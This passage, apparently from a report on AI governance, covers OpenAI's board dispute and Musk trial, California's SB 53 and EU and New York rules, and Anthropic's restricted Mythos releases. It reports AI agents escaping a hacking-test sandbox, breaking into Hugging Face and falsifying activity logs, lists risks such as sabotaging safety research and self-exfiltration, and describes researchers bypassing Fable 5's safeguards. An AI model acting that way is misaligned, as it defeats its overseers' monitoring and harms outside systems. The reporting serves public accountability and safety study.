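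Two other former directors supported parts of her account under oath. Tasha McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and listed resistance to oversight among the board's concerns. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony needs more support than McCauley's.

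Taylor's reply and Toner's account can both be true. The directors may have concluded that they could not rely on Altman for the information they needed to judge safety, even if they did not think any particular product was unsafe. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary could easily think that safety played no part.

*Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) describes Sutskever's deposition, which reached the press in early November 2025. His 52-page memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the independent directors by disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. In court in May 2026, he confirmed that he had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec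 Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little financial reason to embarrass it. But he also weakened the case against Altman. Most or all of the memo's screenshots had come from Murati, and he had not spoken to several of the people he named as witnesses. He called the dismissal rushed and the board inexperienced. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

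He also described a proposal, made the weekend after the dismissal, for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic and for Anthropic to take over the leadership. He opposed it and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

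The pledge was smaller than many people assumed because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 a year later, the team's 20 units would have been 5 percent of the new total. OpenAI also did not explain how it would spread the 20 percent over the four years.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2025). Days after his resignation, the magazine cited about half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team had never received anything close to the pledged 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman, replying to Leike, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" but gave no figures. Leike's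 complaint is a first-hand account of a shortage, but the stronger claim that OpenAI broke its pledge rests on the anonymous sources, and outsiders would need the company's allocation records to check it.

OpenAI moved the team's members into its wider research group after Sutskever and Leike left. Holmes, a reporter at The Information, thought the new structure put more power directly under Altman. In October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that OpenAI was also disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on that team, later told the jury that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work.

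Anonymous sources also said that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). An OpenAI representative confirmed to reporters that the timing was tight but said the company had prepared for it. In an article carried by the Sun Journal, the representative described rehearsals before the model was ready and a plan to release an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming.

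### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Few former employees had spoken out before May 2024. One reason, the news site Vox reported that month, was that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

Altman confirmed that the paperwork contained a clause about cancelling shares. He said OpenAI had never used it, and that he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad power to take back shares. His signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Within days OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised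 not to criticise each other.

This episode left the least room for dispute because reporters had the documents. It also affects how to read the other episodes, because the lack of public complaints from former staff before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had none.

Kokotajlo had left in April without signing. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, which is strong evidence that he meant what he said. In June he helped organise an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of whom signed anonymously.

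The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers reports of illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

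Platformer thought readers who hoped for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed, and the letter itself did describe hardly any problems. It asked for better ways to report them. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff. When reporters asked about further departures that August, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" crucial, according to Fortune (2024).

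In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from taking concerns to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to do so.

### What the court decided

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court a few months later, as SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) recounts. He accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit mission he had funded. OpenAI answered that he was trying to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI.

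The case made far more public than OpenAI had ever volunteered. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reports that before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. But lawyers chose their questions to win a dispute about charity and money. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told them, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

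Safety decisions therefore came up largely as a test of Altman's honesty. The Daily Journal reports that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said that he typically did, that he had occasionally lied, and that the jury should believe his testimony. Miller (2026), of the legal news service MLex, writes that several OpenAI witnesses disputed Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. One was OpenAI's "chief futurist", who said Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's own commitment to safety.

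On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict also did not settle whether Altman had lied about safety reviews. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, DW reports.

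### Changes in governance and whistleblowing since 2024

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when the company gave the committee power to delay releases. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the corporation. The committee stayed with the foundation and can stop a release. Christiano joined the committee in September 2026.

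The directors who dismissed Altman had the formal power to do so but could not make the decision last. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, thinks another such dismissal is unlikely because the newer directors put more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors. Management still makes most day-to-day decisions. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, advised OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group.

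OpenAI staff can speak up about safety more freely than they could in early 2024. The company published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a California law has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026, and OpenAI added another internal reporting process in September 2026. An employee who learned today that a model had skipped a required review could report it through several channels and, after leaving, criticise the company without risking shares under the old exit agreement. The public would still learn of the skipped review only if that employee or OpenAI disclosed it.

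## Safety reports that came late or not at all, and the laws that followed

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety test results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. Both promises were voluntary, and neither set a deadline for reporting on a new model. Between March and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without a system card.

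### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and called it its most intelligent model so far. Anyone with a free account could already use the model when Tulsee Doshi, who headed product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested it for safety but considered the release "experimental". She said Google would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card 22 days after the release, on April 16, and critics complained that it was sparse. Fuller results followed later that spring. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

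OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14. A spokesperson said there would be no separate system card because it was not a frontier model. Whether that broke the 2023 promise depends on what "frontier" means. The promise applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, and it named GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released models that were stronger at reasoning. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, OpenAI put some of its scores on a new web page of safety evaluations but did not publish a system card.

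xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. The company had already missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework. It published no system card and, unlike Google and OpenAI, gave no public reason. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the results stayed private until xAI published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the launch. It published a finished framework the same day.

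Google and xAI both said they had run the tests, and none of this shows that any company skipped them or that the models were dangerous. But the public couldn't check those claims in the first weeks, when millions were starting to use the models. A late model card is still useful to researchers, though it can no longer help anyone decide whether the company should have released the model.

### What SB 53 requires

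On the day Grok 4 launched, the California state senator Scott Wiener amended a bill, SB 53, to require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, as Zeff reported in *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. SB 53 requires neither. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

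One reason the California Legislature gave for the law, in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), was that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", even though major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice.

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies under the same control.

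Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. It must also explain how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The state does not choose the thresholds or decide what should happen when a model reaches one. A company must review its framework every year and may change it at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

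A developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

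For the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff who need to know their contents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the online portal that the office runs for the summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal.

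Companies can easily avoid the duty to explain redactions because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments. A company can leave an embarrassing result out of a summary without redacting anything. The main legal constraint on such omissions is the ban on misleading statements.

The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely told reporters that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, but had never looked at the test results, might still break the law.

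Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee proves in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

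The San Francisco Public Press criticised late amendments that limited these protections to critical safety roles, which excluded thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers and board members. Other employees keep California's general protection for reporting breaches of the law. SB 53 does not give anyone a right to take confidential information to the press, which the "Right to Warn" letter had asked for when other channels failed.

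A large developer that breaks the rules on publishing, reporting or misleading statements, or does not follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company in this group, that is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, even though some of the duties apply to them.

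### Which incidents a developer must report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights. This law would therefore not require a company to report that a foreign government had stolen the weights of its best model if nobody had yet been harmed. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed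 to provoke such behaviour.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A California official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

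The text doesn't clearly support that reading. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed this one to measure how well its models could hack. An outside investigation published in late August, after Snow spoke, found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. It is harder to tell whether this showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase the law does not define. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

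Reporting the attack to the state would not have made it public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office doesn't have to publish its first yearly anonymised summary until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

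Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. He thought the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. Requiring monitoring would not close the reporting gap unless legislators also widened the definition of an incident.

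### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred. Before the act became law, the San Francisco Public Press found it stricter than California's bill, partly because companies would have had to report incidents that created only a potential for serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

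The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Its strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

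Reporting deadlines under the Code depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Unlike California's law, the Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured.

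| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
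| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code also gives regulators more detail about a new model than California officials automatically receive. A signatory sends the AI Office a full report on the model's risks and safeguards, including its reasons for judging the risks acceptable. The public may see less than in California, where large developers must publish a summary of their assessment with every new frontier model. Signatories to the Code have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

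European fines could also be far larger, up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The European Commission had not fined any developer over these duties by early December 2026, though it was reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Grok 4 under the California law

If xAI had launched Grok 4 in July 2026 instead of July 2025, it would have counted as a large developer under the California law. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training the model took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the law's threshold. xAI's own revenue was still small in 2024, but the law adds in the revenue of companies under common control, and Elon Musk also controlled X.

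xAI would have needed a finished safety framework before the launch. A draft with a missed deadline would not have been enough. On launch day at the latest, it would have had to publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Hendrycks's assurance that xAI had run the tests would not have met that duty, and publishing the card six weeks later would have been a violation.

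xAI could still have kept a great deal to itself. It could have summarised its biological tests in a few sentences without giving the questions, the raw scores or the score that would have stopped the launch. If an employee had asked for a delay and Musk had refused, xAI would not have had to mention either the request or the refusal. It would also not have had to explain why an earlier Grok had praised Hitler, because the required summaries cover only catastrophic risk. And if its framework had called for only a few tests, a short report on those few could have complied fully.

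Google's explanation for the missing Gemini card would probably not be a valid excuse under this law. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others for use, even if it calls the release experimental. The only exception is for access given mainly so that outsiders can help develop or evaluate the model, which hardly describes a free app open to the public.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 might still hold under the law, which defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by how it compares with the company's best model. If training GPT-4.1 took fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI could still release it without a report. OpenAI has not published that figure, so outsiders could not easily check. Legislators seem to have seen this problem, since they told California's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies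 are covered, as part of its annual review of the definitions from 2027.

### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

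OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed. But OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

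If a court agreed with Calvin, OpenAI's good faith might not be a defence, because the exception for honest and reasonable mistakes covers misleading statements but not failures to follow a framework. The size of the penalty would still depend on how serious the violation was. If the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI settled its meaning in its own favour in a document published with the model. The clarification would have been more convincing if OpenAI had made it before knowing which reading it needed.

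The September complaint was simpler and concerned risk tiers. In the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May to comply with the law, OpenAI had committed to assessing each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself and for GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers.

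OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. Readers of the Astra card had more reason to look for that assessment than for any other, because OpenAI published the card only weeks after disclosing that its models had escaped from a test.

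This complaint looks stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpreting a disputed phrase. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, the law still required it to publish summaries of the assessments and their results. OpenAI's best reply may be that the system cards already contain the substance of those assessments under other headings. That would be hard to show for loss of control unless the cards include relevant tests, and OpenAI's public answer did not identify any.

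Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", as long as companies follow them. This freedom gives developers a reason to promise less. If OpenAI had never promised to assign risk tiers, the Midas Project could not have complained that they were missing. A company can still lower its legal risk by replacing specific commitments with vague ones, although it must publish and justify the change.

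The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September it subpoenaed OpenAI in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November the state sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. By early December the state had announced no penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project cannot sue for a penalty itself and has no right to see whether OpenAI assigned the missing tiers privately.

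## Dangerous capabilities announced while the details are withheld

In April 2026, Anthropic argued that parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview were too dangerous to publish. It made the same argument with OpenAI in December, about weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. When Google, OpenAI and xAI released models without system cards in 2025, none of them publicly gave this reason for leaving the information out.

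### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

The public first heard about Mythos by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left descriptions of the unreleased model in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that early customers were testing the model, and a spokesperson called it "a step change" in AI performance.

Anthropic made an early version of the model available internally on February 24, after a 24-hour alignment review, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company announced the model on April 7, six weeks later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, cites this gap of "at least six weeks" as an example of risk that rules about public release may miss.

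Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public, mainly because of its skill at hacking. In tests it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because that ability can help attackers break in as well as help defenders fix flaws, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By June the model had found 23,019 security issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

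### The system card and the risk report

The system card is 244 pages long. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that it was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low, but it was less sure about one capability threshold than it had been for any earlier model. A model crosses that threshold when it speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

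Anthropic held back a model whose catastrophic risk it considered low. The main risks it assessed under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It covered hacking in a separate part of the card and said in a footnote that the framework did not require the restricted release. Anthropic was more careful than its own rules required, but those rules did not cover the danger it took most seriously. Outsiders therefore had no published threshold for hacking that they could use to judge a later decision to release a similar model.

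In a second document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic examined whether Mythos Preview might cause harm through its own actions. The model would have to attempt something harmful and succeed, so Anthropic assessed the model's tendencies separately from the company's monitoring and security. It found Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, yet put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk was higher despite the better alignment because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision, so a rare misstep could do more damage.

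Anthropic was reassured partly because earlier models had shown no sign of pursuing dangerous goals and it had built this one in a similar way. It gave that argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was larger.

Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for this model, but said the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Three days after publication, it corrected the report to explain that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. A company has little to gain from inventing such admissions, so they are fairly good evidence that the problems were real, but weaker evidence that Anthropic found all of them.

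Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse AI, and others to protect commercial secrets. It labelled at least one cut, in a discussion of earlier models, as protecting intellectual property, so readers can tell that this cut was not made to prevent misuse. Technical employees could read the full text, and Anthropic promised it to some external reviewers. It said it would ask all reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

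In the system card's overview of the release decision, Anthropic wrote that "we decided" to limit the model to a few partners, without naming the person or committee responsible. The overview also omits what level of hacking skill would have been acceptable for general release and whether anyone at the company disagreed.

### Fable 5 and the Commerce Department's order

On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the version for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5, which it offered only to trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient.

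Anthropic said this was because its safeguards had improved. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on them. It relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Testers from the company, the American and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

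On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to either model (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". A US official confirmed that the department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic.

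Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders could not repeat the comparison without the Amazon report.

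Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government lifted the controls on June 30 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to warn them quickly of serious jailbreaks.

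During the suspension, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to an unexplained decision about a model's safety, but AI companies usually don't explain their own safety decisions to outsiders either.

Developers still offer models in restricted and unrestricted forms. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The same week, OpenAI said it would at first limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

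### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic had published cryptographic research before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described better attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. The attacks did not affect any system in use. On November 30, the company published work on the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside experts saw no threat to existing systems in that work either.

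Two days later, three US agencies issued a more serious warning. AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The agencies did not identify the affected systems and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a faster transition the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

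On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed part of the story. He told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and said it concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

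In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said the findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings "promptly" to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Both companies also moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

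They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check whether they told the government promptly, or whether Anthropic knew of the weaknesses when it filed its prospectus in October.

The British confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or greatly exaggerated the discovery. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how anyone had checked it. The early move to new standards is also persuasive, because replacing cryptography across a large company is expensive, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have little reason to hurry if they thought the danger was minor or far off.

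The July publication supports the companies' stated reason for secrecy, at least for Anthropic, which published its methods when no working systems were at risk but withheld details when some were. The December findings also made both companies' models look impressive, so the companies probably didn't withhold the details to avoid embarrassment.

Partial disclosure also caused problems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. The day before the companies' statement, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that the public had to rely on "breadcrumbs", which might be wrong. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he wrote that the experts who knew the details were,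 as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. He feared that frightened organisations would rush to replace their systems and break important services.

Soghoian also wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can have reasons other than public safety to keep a weakness secret. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover flaws in the mathematics of cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had consulted the government but did not say who made the final decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies wanted to reveal more.

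### Reporting on models before release

Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview focuses on six ways the model could cause harm inside an organisation. It could deliberately do poor safety research, sabotage specific safety projects, plant hidden weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of future models, copy itself outside the organisation, or keep running inside it without permission. The model could have started doing any of these things on February 24, but the public could not read about these risks until April 7.

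Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. They sort the information into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Benefit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; broad differences from the company's public models | Outsiders can notice a jump in ability before release | Rivals may learn the company's strategy and speed up |
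| Usage | Types of task; how long models work without human direction | Shows how much harm an error could do | May expose valuable working methods |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, how the company stress-tested it, and results of misalignment tests | Outside experts can look for weaknesses | Precise details could help someone evade the monitoring |
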